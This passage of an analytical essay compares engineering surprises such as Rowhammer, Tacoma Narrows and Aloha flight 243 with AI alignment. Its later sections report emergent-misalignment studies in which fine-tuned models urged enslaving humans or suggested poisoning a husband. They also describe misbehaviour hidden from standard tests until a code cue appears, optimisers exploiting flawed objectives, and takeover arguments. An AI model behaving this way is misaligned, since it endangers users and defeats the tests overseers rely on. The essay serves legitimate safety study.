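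Most of these defences also rely on the damage staying close to the row in use. In October 2025, Yüksel and colleagues reported an effect called ColumnDisturb, which spreads along the columns. Opening one row changes the voltage on columns that connect it to thousands of others. Rowhammer and RowPress affect only a few rows at once, but ColumnDisturb affected up to 3,072 in their tests. Refreshing only the immediate neighbours would leave nearly all of those rows unprotected.

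ColumnDisturb is less urgent than its reach suggests, because most of the errors appeared only when the researchers left the memory without a refresh for longer than normal. But one module had errors after 63.6 milliseconds, just under the standard refresh interval of 64 milliseconds, and newer chips generally failed sooner than older ones. According to the paper's simulations, refreshing all the memory often enough to prevent such errors would reduce a computer's throughput by about 42 per cent. Refreshing only the rows at risk that often would avoid roughly 70 per cent of that loss.

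DDR5, the memory standard that followed DDR4, includes an optional counter for how often each row is opened. When a count gets close to a limit, the chip makes the processor pause and refreshes the rows at risk. This removes the need to guess which rows a program is using heavily, but someone still has to choose the limit. Each opening also adds the same amount to the count however long the row stays open, so Wang and colleagues propose adjusting the counters for that time.

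Cojocar and Leong think Rowhammer is "unlikely to be solved completely" and recommend several layers of defence. They also acknowledge that memory compatibility tests have not usually included resistance to Rowhammer. Intel now works with independent laboratories that test for it.

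## New physics or existing knowledge left unused

Rowhammer surprised chipmakers even though they already knew that memory cells could disturb each other. Most of the nine cases similarly combine surprise with some relevant prior knowledge. Three questions help separate what was new from what was known: whether the mechanism was already in print, whether people in the designers' own field knew about it, and whether an affordable test could have revealed it.

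"Unapplied knowledge" means that somebody had already described the failure mechanism, but the people who designed or approved the system did not use that knowledge. The table applies the term only where the existing knowledge already covered that kind of structure or material, since somebody usually knew of the effect somewhere and a broader definition would fit nearly every case. "New setting" means a known effect in an unfamiliar material, size or combination. Composites, high-strength steel and memory chips each have two rows because their episodes fall into different categories.

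| Episode | In print beforehand? | Known in the designers' field? | Affordable test? | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tacoma Narrows, 1940 | Yes | Old bridge failures yes, flutter theory hardly | Yes, a model in a wind tunnel | New setting |
| Millennium Bridge, 2000 | Yes | By a few specialists | Yes, a crowd on the finished bridge | Unapplied knowledge |
| Windscale, 1952 | Little, because of secrecy | In outline | Partly, by heating irradiated samples | New setting |
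| Titanium fan hub, 2017 | Yes, for other alloys | Yes, but engineers thought this alloy safe | No, small specimens missed it | New setting |
| Air Transat rudder, 2005 | Yes, as separate effects | Yes, as separate effects | Yes, pressure cycles | New setting |
| Titan submersible, 2023 | Yes | Yes | Yes, scale models | Unapplied knowledge |
| Silver Bridge, 1967 | Not for this kind of steel | No | No, cracks took decades | New setting |
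| Bay Bridge rods, 2013 | Yes | Yes | Yes, loading rods in salt water | Unapplied knowledge |
| High-alumina cement roofs, 1973–74 | Yes | Yes | Yes, storing samples in hot water | Unapplied knowledge |
| Tin whiskers after lead-free rules | Yes | Unevenly | Partly, since growth can take years | Unapplied knowledge |
| Alpha particles in memory, 1970s | Yes, for radiation detectors | No | Yes, a radioactive source | New setting |
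| Rowhammer, about 2010 | In general form | Yes, in general form | Yes, opening one row repeatedly | New setting |

None of the twelve episodes needed new fundamental physics to explain it. Wigner energy comes closest, because nobody had seen it before reactors existed, yet Wigner predicted it from what physicists already knew about neutrons and crystals. Specialists still argue about whiskers, hydrogen and Rowhammer, but only about how known processes combine. The engineers involved deserve only mild criticism for this, because a designer can know every relevant law of physics and still be unable to say where a whisker will grow.

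These cases were chosen because they surprised people, so the seven "new setting" rows and five "unapplied knowledge" rows don't show how engineering usually fails. Several cases could also be classified differently. A strict reader might call the Millennium Bridge a new setting, because published reports of swaying footbridges gave its designers no force to calculate with. The fan hub would change from "new setting" to "unapplied knowledge" if the rival manufacturer that began studying dwell fatigue in the same alloy in 2007 had published its work.

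Tacoma is the hardest case to classify. According to NASA (2013), John Roebling had studied the early suspension bridges that failed and concluded that wind was their greatest threat. He used heavy decks, stiffening trusses and steadying cables. Henry Petroski writes in American Scientist that later designers considered Roebling's diagonal cables redundant and left them out. Bridge designs had kept these protections against wind after people forgot the reason for them. Lead in solder protected electronics in much the same way.

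An affordable test existed in eight of the twelve episodes, so cost was rarely the main obstacle. But someone had to suspect the failure mechanism before they could choose the test.

### Sibly and Walker's thirty-year pattern

In 1977 the bridge researchers Sibly and Walker offered a general explanation of why such suspicions come too late. According to the structural engineer Sean Brady, they examined 143 accidents and picked out a series of bridge failures: the Dee in 1847, the Tay in Scotland in 1879, Quebec in 1907, Tacoma in 1940, and two box-girder bridges, in Wales and Australia, in 1970.

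In their account, the first bridges of a new form are designed cautiously, and some effect is too small to matter. Success encourages longer and lighter versions. Designers gradually forget the assumptions behind their method, while the neglected effect grows with scale until it determines whether the bridge stands. The accidents came from "the unwitting introduction of a new type of behaviour", although the engineers had provided all the strength that accepted methods required.

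A column shows how a minor effect can take over. A short column fails when the load crushes it, and a long one when it bends sideways, or buckles. The buckling load of a slender column is

P = π²EI / L²

where E is the stiffness of the material, I depends on the shape of the cross-section and L is the length. Suppose a column would buckle at three times its crushing load. An engineer can ignore buckling. Doubling the length leaves the crushing load alone but cuts the buckling load to a quarter, so the column now buckles at three-quarters of the load that would crush it.

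Compression members buckled in the Quebec Bridge, which was to have the longest cantilever span in the world. Invention & Technology's *How Engineers Lose Touch* quotes a comment that engineers had applied rules proven on ordinary columns to enormous steel pillars without supporting experiments. The Tay Bridge fits this pattern of untested scaling less well, because none of its spans was longer than those other engineers had built. The president of the court of inquiry called it badly designed, built and maintained.

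Sibly and Walker wondered whether thirty years was long enough for one generation of engineers to lose touch with the next. They presented the timing only as "a point for discussion".

### Petroski's forecast for 2000

Petroski, a professor of civil engineering at Duke University, took the timing more seriously. In 1993 he named the cable-stayed bridge, whose deck hangs from straight cables fixed to towers, as the type most likely to fail around 2000. His reasons, restated in a 2006 article for AISC, the American steel construction institute, resembled Sibly and Walker's. Engineers had first intended cable-stayed bridges for spans of up to 1,200 feet, but by the 1990s spans were approaching 3,000 feet. Cables were also vibrating unexpectedly, often in the rain. The Geophysical Institute's *Bridge into Troubled Waters* reported more bluntly that he had predicted the catastrophic failure of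 a major cable-stayed bridge.

That did not happen. In 2004 Petroski proposed that two swaying footbridges, the Solférino in Paris and the Millennium Bridge in London, had fulfilled the prediction instead. After a highway bridge collapsed in Minneapolis in 2007, he said in Discover's *The Man Who Predicted the Bridge Collapse. Kind Of* (2007) that the date "might still be in the range". Brady reports that Petroski later excluded Minneapolis because undersized connecting plates, not a new type of behaviour, had caused that collapse.

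The original dates are strikingly regular, with gaps of 32, 28, 33 and 30 years. If the three middle dates had fallen at random between 1847 and 1970, the chance of every gap being at least 28 years would have been

(1 − 4 × 28/123)³ ≈ 0.0007

or about 1 in 1,400. But the dates are not a random sample. Sibly and Walker chose a handful of failures from a much larger collection, using a criterion (a new type of behaviour in an established form) that leaves room for judgement. With so many accidents to choose from, a regular series is much easier to find.

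The footbridges don't support Petroski's forecast, because they are a different type of bridge from the one he named and neither collapsed. If swaying under a crowd counts as a failure, the series should also include the Erlach footbridge in 1972 and the Auckland Harbour Bridge in 1975, and the thirty-year gap disappears. Petroski has suggested 2030 as the next test, but it will be a poor test unless somebody decides in advance which bridges and which years would count against the theory.

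The argument about stretching a successful form doesn't depend on the timing of failures, and it holds up better. It describes Tacoma, the large fan hub and the shrinking memory cell well, but it is less useful for tin whiskers or the Bay Bridge rods, where the trouble came from changing a material or combining familiar choices.

### Aloha Airlines flight 243

The sociologist John Downer thinks engineers would miss some failures even if they forgot nothing. His main example is a Boeing 737 that lost 18 feet of its upper fuselage at 24,000 feet over Hawaii on 28 April 1988. The wind swept a flight attendant out of the cabin, and the pilots landed with everyone else alive.

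FAA's *Boeing 737-200* explains how the damage developed. On early 737s, neighbouring skin panels overlapped by about three inches, and glue was supposed to carry the load between them. The glue was difficult to apply and sometimes failed to stick. Moisture then got in and corroded the metal, and the rivets carried the load instead. Each rivet head sat in a hole that tapered to a sharp edge, which concentrated the stress. Small cracks grew at many neighbouring rivets and suddenly joined into a long one.

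Boeing had planned for a rupture. Reinforcing strips called tear straps divided the skin into 10-inch squares, and a crack that reached a strap was supposed to turn, opening a small flap that would release the air safely. The design allowed for cracks up to 40 inches long. Boeing tested the design by driving two 15-inch blades into a pressurised section. The company also pressurised half a fuselage 150,000 times, twice the design life, without producing a major crack.

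The Aloha aircraft had made only 89,680 flights, but it was 19 years old, had faulty glue and flew in warm, salty air. Boeing had tested a new, properly glued fuselage in a dry building. The blade test could not show what would happen when dozens of small cracks joined along a row of rivets.

Downer (2010), in *Anatomy of a Disaster*, uses the term "epistemic accident" for a failure caused by a well-founded engineering belief that turned out to be false. He argues that an unlimited number of real-world conditions might matter, and engineers can reproduce only some of them in a test. They use their existing theories to choose which ones, so a mistake in the theory can also appear in the test, and no amount of care removes this risk entirely.

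Downer contrasts epistemic accidents with what the sociologist Charles Perrow called normal accidents, in which several small faults combine in a complicated system. Such a coincidence is unlikely to occur twice, and engineers learn little from it about any one part. An epistemic accident is likely to recur in similar machines until somebody finds the false belief behind it. Downer also expects more epistemic accidents in innovative designs, where engineers have less experience to reveal their mistakes.

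### Whether anyone could have foreseen it

NTSB's *Aloha Airlines, Flight 243, Boeing 737-200, N73711*, however, blames the airline's maintenance programme for missing the damage, and also faults the FAA and Boeing. Airlines had first reported corrosion in the 737's fuselage joints in 1970. Boeing redesigned the joint in 1972 and in 1974 told airlines to look for fatigue cracks, before anyone had found one in service. In 1987 the FAA ordered inspections of only one pair of joints, although cracks had also appeared elsewhere. The Aloha fuselage failed at a joint that the order didn't cover. A passenger had noticed a crack while boarding.

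Other research from the 1970s supports this view. The sociologist Barry Turner found unheeded warnings before every disaster he studied and called such events failures of foresight. In *Analysis of Structural Failures*, Blockley (1977) assessed 23 major structural accidents and found that human error was the dominant cause.

Downer replies that warnings look clear only in hindsight. Working machines have many small oddities, and investigators pick out the few that preceded a disaster. Suppose 1 design in 1,000 has a hidden dangerous mechanism and always shows an oddity before it fails, while 1 in 20 of the harmless designs shows a similar oddity. Investigators will find a warning before every failure. But only about 1 in 50 of the oddities will come from a dangerous design, so an engineer who stopped work at each one would nearly always be wrong.

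This answer works well for vague warnings, such as a bridge that moves a little in the wind, but it is weak when somebody has named both the part and the failure process, as Adam Neville did for high-alumina cement and Boeing did for its joints. The FAA's account partly supports both sides, since it says the joints' history was widely known but its implications were not fully understood.

Whether the belief was well founded depends on when one judges it. Boeing had good reason to trust the tear straps when it designed the 737. But from 1974 airlines reported that the straps were coming unstuck, so by 1988 the belief was no longer well founded. Downer (2019), in *On Ignorance and Apocalypse*, finds the same difficulty with the Fukushima nuclear plant. Its flood defences reflected the best earthquake science when it was designed, but he accepts that they may no longer have done so by the accident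 in 2011.

Downer says his argument doesn't depend on Aloha. He argues that if some accidents result from false beliefs, and even the best-supported belief can be false, then epistemic accidents must exist. This argument is sound, but it doesn't show that epistemic accidents are common. In 2010 he allowed that many or most failures might come from organisational errors. The titanium fan hub is a better example than Aloha, because extensive tests and a long service record supported the belief that its alloy was safe.

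### How airliners became reliable

If tests can always miss something, the safety of airliners needs explaining. Regulators expect a critical system to run for an average of a billion hours between failures. Downer points out in *The Aviation Paradox* (2017) that demonstrating this with one test system would take more than 114,000 years.

Engineers therefore test parts and combine the results. If each of two engines has a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing on a flight, and the failures are independent, both will fail on 1 flight in 100 million. But a flock of birds can hit both engines. If even 1 per cent of engine failures have a cause that stops both, the chance of losing both rises to about 1 in a million, a hundred times higher. The estimate depends on this percentage, which is small and hard to measure beforehand.

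Downer attributes the reliability of airliners mostly to long service and cautious change. Manufacturers keep to one basic design, fly it for an enormous number of hours, investigate what goes wrong and make small corrections. They adopted composites and electronic flight controls only after military aircraft had used them for decades. In practice, he argues, regulators predict that a new airliner will be about as reliable as the last one because it is nearly the same machine.

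Downer offers Concorde as the exception that supports the rule. It broke with the standard design and had one fatal crash in about 50,000 flights, a rate he considers at least ten times worse than that of ordinary airliners. But one crash is very little evidence, and is statistically compatible with a true rate between about 1 in 9,000 flights and 1 in 2 million.

The history of Aloha also suggests that experience and analysis work together. The accident showed engineers what to test, and the FAA then began to require full-scale fatigue tests showing that widespread cracking would not occur within an aircraft's design life. Downer wrote in 2010 that there had never been another incident like Aloha, but widespread fatigue damage has continued to occur. The Flight Safety Foundation reports about a dozen later cases that the FAA discussed, including a hidden 20-inch crack that mechanics found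 in a Boeing 727 in 1998.

### What each view implies for prevention

Those who think most failures are foreseeable want existing knowledge to reach the people making decisions. *Learning from 15 Failures*, published by the Institution of Structural Engineers, proposes a databank of accidents and near misses. Before the Aloha accident, Boeing had reviewed the airline's maintenance and found that its busiest 737s were deteriorating, but discussed this only with the airline. The NTSB asked for clearer rules on what companies must report. Such measures would have helped most in the episodes classed as unapplied knowledge, provided that somebody had the authority to act on a warning. OceanGate's chief executive received many warnings, but they did not prevent the accident.

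If Downer is right, engineers should change designs slowly, use new ones first where a failure would do less harm, and thoroughly investigate whatever breaks. His view justifies the long search for the fan hub in Greenland, because parts in other aircraft may have been designed on the same false belief. Downer admits that companies could also use his view to excuse a careless failure as unavoidable, and he has no simple rule for telling careless failures from unavoidable ones. But in *What Boeing's Door-Plug Debacle Says About the Future of Aviation Safety*, he treats the blowout of a 737 panel in January 2024, apparently caused by missing bolts, as an ordinary and preventable mistake.

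Learning from service also requires many similar machines and failures that society can tolerate. Downer argues that nuclear reactors are too few and too varied in design to build up a useful record. Long-span bridges have the same problem, so their designers have to rely more on model tests, spare damping and warnings from other fields.

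## Whether the cases narrow the contrast with AI

Reactor designers have few similar machines to learn from, but they do have a theory of how neutrons behave. Nate Soares of MIRI argues in *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies* (2023) that AI developers have nothing comparable. He writes that early AI researchers tried to develop a theory of cognition and failed. Their successors train enormous neural networks on enormous amounts of data, which produces capable systems but no explanation of how they work.

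Soares also proposes a test of whether researchers really understand a trained model. If they did, they could write small programs by hand that do parts of what the model does. They could also identify the model's odd failures in advance instead of finding them by trial and error.

Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's founder, liken the AI field to alchemy in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Yudkowsky returns to the comparison in *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (2026). Medieval alchemists had many observations and some recipes that worked, but they didn't know which new recipes would work or why. He offers metallurgy as a politer comparison, because metalworkers before the twentieth century improved their alloys without knowing their crystal structure. MIRI's reliability engineer contrasts industry's causal models and failure records with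 AI companies' benchmarks, and calls it "borderline impossible" to predict a new model's capabilities before developing it.

### What the engineering cases change

Mature fields have also approved designs without identifying the mechanism that would destroy them. Nobody knew how the Silver Bridge's steel would age outdoors. The makers of the Air France fan hub and the Air Transat rudder tested them extensively but missed the processes that later broke them. These engineers had causal models and test records, but their models left out the process that caused the failure. The contrast with AI is therefore too strong if it means that engineers know in advance how their products will fail.

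A commenter on Soares's essay disputes the contrast on other grounds, arguing that a working machine often comes before the theory. The Wright brothers started from published aerodynamic data, found that much of it was wrong and built their own database. They solved the problem of control once their gliders flew well enough for them to study it. Telford's Menai Bridge is a similar case. But the Wrights could measure the forces on a wing directly, and a crash endangered only the pilot.

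Defenders of the contrast can reply that engineers could usually explain a failure afterwards, calculate a limit and redesign. This is true of Tacoma, where wind-tunnel tests soon gave a critical wind speed, but less true of other cases. Arup cured the Millennium Bridge's sway while believing a doubtful explanation. Adding lead to tin nearly always prevents whiskers, though nobody can predict their growth. Chipmakers can neither fully explain Rowhammer nor reliably prevent it. Engineers often lacked an agreed explanation, but they usually had a measured limit or a dependable remedy.

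### A surprise in trained models

In February 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues reported an unexpected result that allows the same test for AI. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025) describes the experiment. The researchers fine-tuned several large language models, which means they trained them further on a small, specialised dataset. It contained 6,000 requests for computer code, each with an answer that had a security flaw, and nothing in the data labelled the code as insecure.

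The models that learned to write insecure code also gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. One said that AIs should enslave humans. When a user said she was tired of her husband, a model suggested baking him muffins containing antifreeze. Betley and colleagues named this effect "emergent misalignment", meaning that training on a narrow task makes a model behave harmfully on unrelated subjects.

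After the fine-tuning, GPT-4o, then the model behind most versions of ChatGPT, gave such answers 20 per cent of the time on eight selected questions and 5.9 per cent of the time on a larger set of 48. Without the fine-tuning, it almost never did. The lower figure is the better estimate of how common the behaviour was. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) points out that the researchers chose the eight questions after seeing interesting answers, whereas they had fixed the set of 48 in advance.

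The team discovered this by accident while studying whether models can describe their own behaviour. They began looking for wider problems after the model rated its own alignment at 40 out of 100. *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* (Soligo, Turner and colleagues, 2026) cites a pre-registered survey in which experts did not expect the result. The survey is better evidence of surprise than we have for most of the engineering cases, where investigators had to reconstruct what people had believed.

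Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced the effect in GPT-4o, but found it consistently in only 2 of the 12 open models they trained on insecure code. Both of those models had more than 200 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. Other training data produce the effect in more models. Quanta reports that models trained on small datasets of bad medical or financial advice gave harmful answers about 40 per cent of the time.

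### How far explanation has come

OpenAI offered a detailed explanation within four months. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) compared GPT-4o before and after fine-tuning on wrong answers. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates a model's internal activity into features that people can often interpret. From 2.1 million features, they picked the 1,000 whose activity had risen most, then artificially strengthened each one to see what it did.

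Ten features strongly controlled misalignment. The most powerful, named the "toxic persona", normally responds to quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o give harmful answers, and weakening it made the fine-tuned models behave better. Wang and colleagues infer that GPT-4o learned this persona from its original training text and that fine-tuning on bad answers amplifies it. These interventions are good evidence that the feature helps cause the behaviour, but other features matter too. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* reports that the activity of some features falls during fine-tuning and that restoring it can re-align the model.

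Two papers support parts of this account. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found similar features in four open models and traced them to web texts about villains and domination. Strengthening a single feature produced misalignment rates of up to 62 per cent. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) examined attention heads, the components that pass information between words. Three of the five highest-ranked head locations were the same in every misaligned version, although heads in the same location may have different functions.

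In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) dispute the idea of a common cause. They trained an open model, Olmo, on bad medical advice, then removed the internal direction they associated with its misalignment. This reduced harmful answers from 4.5 to 1.3 per cent. But removing the same direction from a copy of Olmo trained on insecure code increased harmful answers to 15.3 per cent.

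Li and colleagues also reject the persona explanation. Their fine-tuned models were most harmful on prompts that resembled the training data, whereas models instructed to be evil showed no such pattern on average. But that average combines opposite results, which weakens the second finding. In Olmo, the instructions produced as strong a pattern as fine-tuning did, while in Google's Gemma they produced the reverse.

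A model can learn to misbehave only within the task it is trained on, but Soligo and colleagues found that general misbehaviour was a more stable and more efficient solution. This may explain why training produces misbehaviour beyond the task, though not exactly where it will appear.

Some of the reported behaviour may come from the experiments themselves. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few good examples seemed to cure misaligned models almost at once, but differences in response length explained most of the effect. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) concludes that the cause remains open. Each explanation rests on different data, models and training methods, so nobody can yet test them fairly against each other. But the lack of an agreed explanation does not by itself set AI apart, since specialists still argue about tin whiskers after more than seventy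 years and AI researchers have had less than two years to explain this behaviour.

### What researchers can predict and repair

Li and colleagues can partly predict which prompts will produce harmful answers before they fine-tune a model. They run the original model on the training prompts and average its internal activity to get a central point μ. For a new prompt with activity x, the distance from that point is

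d = 1 − (x · μ) / (|x| |μ|)

In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026), Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues expect the answer to be more harmful after training when the distance is smaller. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the average rank correlation between distance and harmfulness was −0.73, where −1 would be a perfect inverse ranking. They also report that a model's activity before fine-tuning could predict its alignment scores afterwards.

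The correlation overstates how well the method works for a single prompt. Li and colleagues averaged the scores of up to 20 prompts at a time, which smooths out much of the variation, and reported the result from the best-performing network layer. Distance also failed to predict the effect of trivial changes to a question. Adding random characters or word fragments to the end spread the harmfulness scores over 50 points or more on a 100-point scale. A more detailed method predicted these effects moderately well, but it needed scores from the fine-tuned model. Researchers can therefore rank subjects by risk, but unlike a bridge engineer, who can state a critical wind speed, they can't state a distance beyond which a model is safe.

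The toxic persona feature is closer to a precursor, because its activity sometimes rose before OpenAI's ordinary tests showed any misalignment. The company has proposed using such features as an early warning during training.

Misalignment at first looked easy to fix. In *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025), OpenAI reports that training a misaligned GPT-4o on 120 examples of secure code brought its misalignment score back to 0 per cent. Schreiber and Goldstein found that models usually learn the task before they become misaligned. In five of seven cases, stopping the training early avoided misalignment and kept at least 90 per cent of the new skill.

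In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) then showed that a repair can hide the behaviour without removing it. They mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful conversation during training and tested the models both with plain questions and with an instruction to put the answer in a code template. The table shows how often the models gave misaligned answers.

| Model | Insecure code in training data | Plain questions | With code template |
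|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 20% | Under 0.4% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o | 90% | Under 0.4% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 20% | Under 2.1% | 31.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 90% | Under 2.1% | 43.3% |

Retraining had a similar weakness. After training models on insecure code, the researchers retrained them on up to 10,000 examples of good conversation. The models could then pass the standard tests but still misbehave when a prompt contained something that looked like code. This doesn't directly contradict OpenAI's result, because OpenAI retrained its model on secure code instead. Stopping training early may have the same limit, because one of Schreiber and Goldstein's early-stopped models behaved like the fully trained version when given prompts designed to provoke it.

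MIRI's engineer calls this a hidden failure, a term from oil refining. An evident failure shows itself in normal operation, while a hidden one, such as a flat spare tyre, appears only when somebody needs the part. Engineering has many hidden failures too, including the crack in the Air France fan hub. But engineers who know the mechanism can often choose an inspection that finds the flaw, such as ultrasound for a buried crack. Nobody has a list of all the cues that might trigger emergent misalignment.

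### Mars Observer and Castle Bravo

Yudkowsky thinks surprises in engineering should make people more worried about AI. His main example is Mars Observer, an $813 million NASA probe launched in September 1992. NASA lost contact with it 330 days later, three days before it was due to enter orbit around Mars. The most likely explanation is that fuel and oxidiser vapours leaked past a valve, collected in the pipes during the long flight and exploded when the engine restarted.

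NASA had experience with earlier probes, knew the relevant physics almost exactly and could test parts in a vacuum chamber, but no test on Earth reproduced eleven months of slow leakage without gravity. Yudkowsky argues that if so much knowledge was not enough for a fairly simple machine, AI developers should expect worse, because they understand far less about how their systems work inside.

The argument rebuts the view that the engineering record is reassuring, because learning that bridge designers knew less than people supposed doesn't improve anyone's knowledge of neural networks. But we can't tell from one lost probe how often such projects fail. Viking 1, Yudkowsky's own example, worked on Mars for six years before a faulty update ended the mission. The risk from a surprise also depends on a system's safety margin, and many roofs made with high-alumina cement had enough to remain sound.

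*Which Future?* (Nielsen, 2026) describes a more dangerous miscalculation. In 1954 the United States tested a thermonuclear bomb, Castle Bravo, at Bikini Atoll. Its designers expected a yield of 6 megatons and got 15, and the fallout exposed more than a thousand people to serious radiation. The fuel contained two forms of lithium. The designers believed that only lithium-6 would add to the explosion, but lithium-7 also turned into tritium, a heavy form of hydrogen that fuses easily. Their calculation left out this reaction, and a safety factor of 1.5 on the calculated yield would have allowed for only 9 megatons.

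Physicists had got a more important calculation right. In 1946 they concluded that a thermonuclear explosion would not ignite the nitrogen in the atmosphere. MIRI's engineer quotes online material for Yudkowsky and Soares's book, which says that the physicist Arthur Compton would have left the bomb project if the chance of ignition had been above 3 in a million. For human extinction from AI, the engineer has to use the median answer from a 2023 survey of AI experts, which was 5 or 10 per cent depending on the wording of the question. That figure summarizes opinions, and nobody has a calculation to check it against.

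Nielsen's lesson is different from Yudkowsky's. He worries that advanced AI will speed up the discovery of dangers latent in nature, which even an obedient system could help someone find. Castle Bravo supports that concern more directly than it supports any claim about how trained models behave.

### Only one critical try

Yudkowsky and Soares think the most serious difference is that a failure of superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) might leave nobody to learn from it. Developers can experiment safely only on systems too weak to overpower humanity. Their methods must then work the first time a system is strong enough to do so.

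Soares compares this to choosing a dictator by giving a man pretend power over a small town. The test shows how he behaves while the townspeople can still stop him, not what he'll do with an army. A good theory can also fail outside its tested range. Soares's example is Newton's mechanics, which works well for satellites but not for objects travelling near the speed of light. At 30 kilometres a second, Newton's formula for kinetic energy is wrong by less than one part in 100 million. At half the speed of light, it gives a value 19 per cent too low.

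Yudkowsky also doubts that developers can count on correcting a system later. NASA built Viking 1 to accept software updates by radio. In November 1982, an update meant to protect the lander's battery overwrote the software that pointed its antenna, and it could receive no more updates.

*Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, replies to an earlier version of the argument. Christiano says Yudkowsky often blurs the claim that people must succeed on the first critical try with the claim that they can learn nothing from earlier failures. He expects experiments with weaker systems to teach researchers a lot about alignment. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith similarly argues in *On first critical tries in AI alignment* that people can learn from failures that don't destroy them, and might even catch an AI attempting to take over.

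Yudkowsky answers that he never denied this. He points out that NASA learned from earlier probes and still lost Mars Observer, and he says the question is whether people learn enough. He compares safe experiments to lending someone ten dollars to find out whether to trust them with a billion. He also argues that many survivable steps don't make a whole project survivable, just as France in 1940 could survive losing many skirmishes but not losing the war.

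This leaves a disagreement about how well lessons from weak systems carry over to strong ones. As one commenter on Yudkowsky's post objects, his historical examples cannot settle this question for AI. The engineering cases suggest that lessons carry over when the smaller test includes the mechanism that causes the failure. Wind tunnel tests of model bridge decks reproduced flutter, but small titanium specimens rarely contained the large crystal clusters that broke the fan hub.

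Emergent misalignment gives each side some support. The failure was survivable, and within months researchers had found a possible warning signal and several repairs. But training on insecure code had little effect on most smaller models. GPT-4o mini showed no misalignment unless the researchers asked it for code, so a team that tested only that model could easily have missed the problem. Once researchers had seen the effect in a large model, they found training data that produced it in smaller ones, where they could study it cheaply. They could not work in that order if a failure first appeared in a system people could no longer stop.

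## Physical failures and systems that optimise

Emergent misalignment resembles the engineering surprises in that nobody was looking for it when it appeared. But one objection to the comparison applies however well anyone understands neural networks. The wind at the Tacoma Narrows would have been the same if the bridge's deck had been twice as heavy, whereas an optimising system searches among options for those that score well on some measure. If a flaw in its objective, tests or safeguards lets a bad option score well, the system may find that option and use it.

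### Chance and search

Suppose one option in a million exploits such a flaw. A single random draw will almost never meet it. Now suppose a system examines N options and keeps the one with the highest score, and that exploits always outscore honest options. The system ends up with an exploit whenever the N options include at least one, so the chance is

P = 1 − (1 − 1/1,000,000)^N

| Options examined | Chance of choosing an exploit |
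|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0001% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% |
| 100,000 | 9.5% |
| 1,000,000 | 63% |
| 10,000,000 | 99.995% |

Making exploits rarer is therefore a weak defence against search. If exploits become ten times rarer, the rate of chance failures falls to a tenth, but a search that checks ten times as many options is still about as likely to find one.

The result holds only if exploits score highest. If the best honest option outscores every exploit, the search rejects any exploit it finds and is safer than choosing at random. More searching is dangerous only when the measure overrates some bad options.

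Random draws are also a slow way to find failures. In *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, a talk to alignment researchers, the security specialist Nicholas Carlini shows an image classifier that recognises a tabby cat with 88 per cent confidence. After changes to the pixels that people can hardly see, it labels the picture guacamole with 99 per cent confidence. Training adjusts a model's parameters step by step to reduce its errors, and the attack adjusts the picture's pixels in the same way to increase the error.

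A simplified calculation shows why random noise rarely has this effect. Suppose a picture consists of a million numbers, and a small change to any of them moves the classifier's score up or down by one unit, depending on the direction of the change. If all the numbers change in random directions, the effects mostly cancel, and the score typically moves by about √1,000,000, or 1,000 units. An attacker who chooses the direction of every change can move the score by 1,000,000 units, a thousand times as much, with changes of the same size.

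Carlini infers that if someone deliberately trying to cause a failure can't, chance won't cause it either, so a determined attack is a good way to estimate the worst case. But a weak attack will underestimate how bad the worst case is. One published defence seemed to withstand its designers' own attack, but that attack was raising the classifier's accuracy instead of lowering it. Carlini changed one character in the code, which reversed the direction of the search, and accuracy fell from 92 per cent to 5 per cent.

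Physical loads also expose weak points. The flight 66 fan hub, for example, cracked at an unusually bad macro-zone. A large hub is more likely to contain such a zone for the same reason that a long search is more likely to include an exploit. But a load can act only on weak points that a part already has, and it gets no better at exposing them. A search can produce options that nobody has built or imagined, and can use the result of one attempt to guide the next.

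### Whether AI safety is a security problem

Yudkowsky argues that AI safety needs the habits of computer security. In his view, a bridge engineer has to find one design that stands up, while a security engineer needs a design that defeats every attack an opponent can think of. Surviving past attacks doesn't prove that a design will survive the next one, so security specialists assume that a new scheme is broken, invite outsiders to attack it, and fix odd faults even when they look harmless.

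He worries more about a powerful AI than about human hackers. Such an AI would look for the best way to satisfy its objective, which might be one its designers never considered. For example, the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber thought that an AI rewarded for getting better at compressing what it observes would take up science and art, since both reveal patterns. But the AI could score far higher by generating long streams of encrypted zeros, which look random, and then revealing the key, which would suddenly let it compress each stream to a very short description.

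Quintin Pope, an alignment researcher who put the risk of AI doom at about 5 per cent, replied in 2023 that the laws governing training are not adversaries. Attackers adapt to a security product that blocks 99 per cent of new attacks, and it soon blocks almost none, but the training process will not change to defeat an alignment method that works 99 per cent of the time. Pope also distinguishes what a system does from what it wants. Water, for example, settles at the lowest level it can reach but doesn't dig out the lake bed to get lower.

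Pope accepts that users attack finished models, and that a badly misaligned AI would be an adversary. He wants researchers to avoid creating one, because he doubts that anyone could defend against adversaries of every level of intelligence. One commenter replied that training is neutral but still searches for a program that scores well. Developers therefore have to ask which unintended programs would also score well before they decide what to reward.

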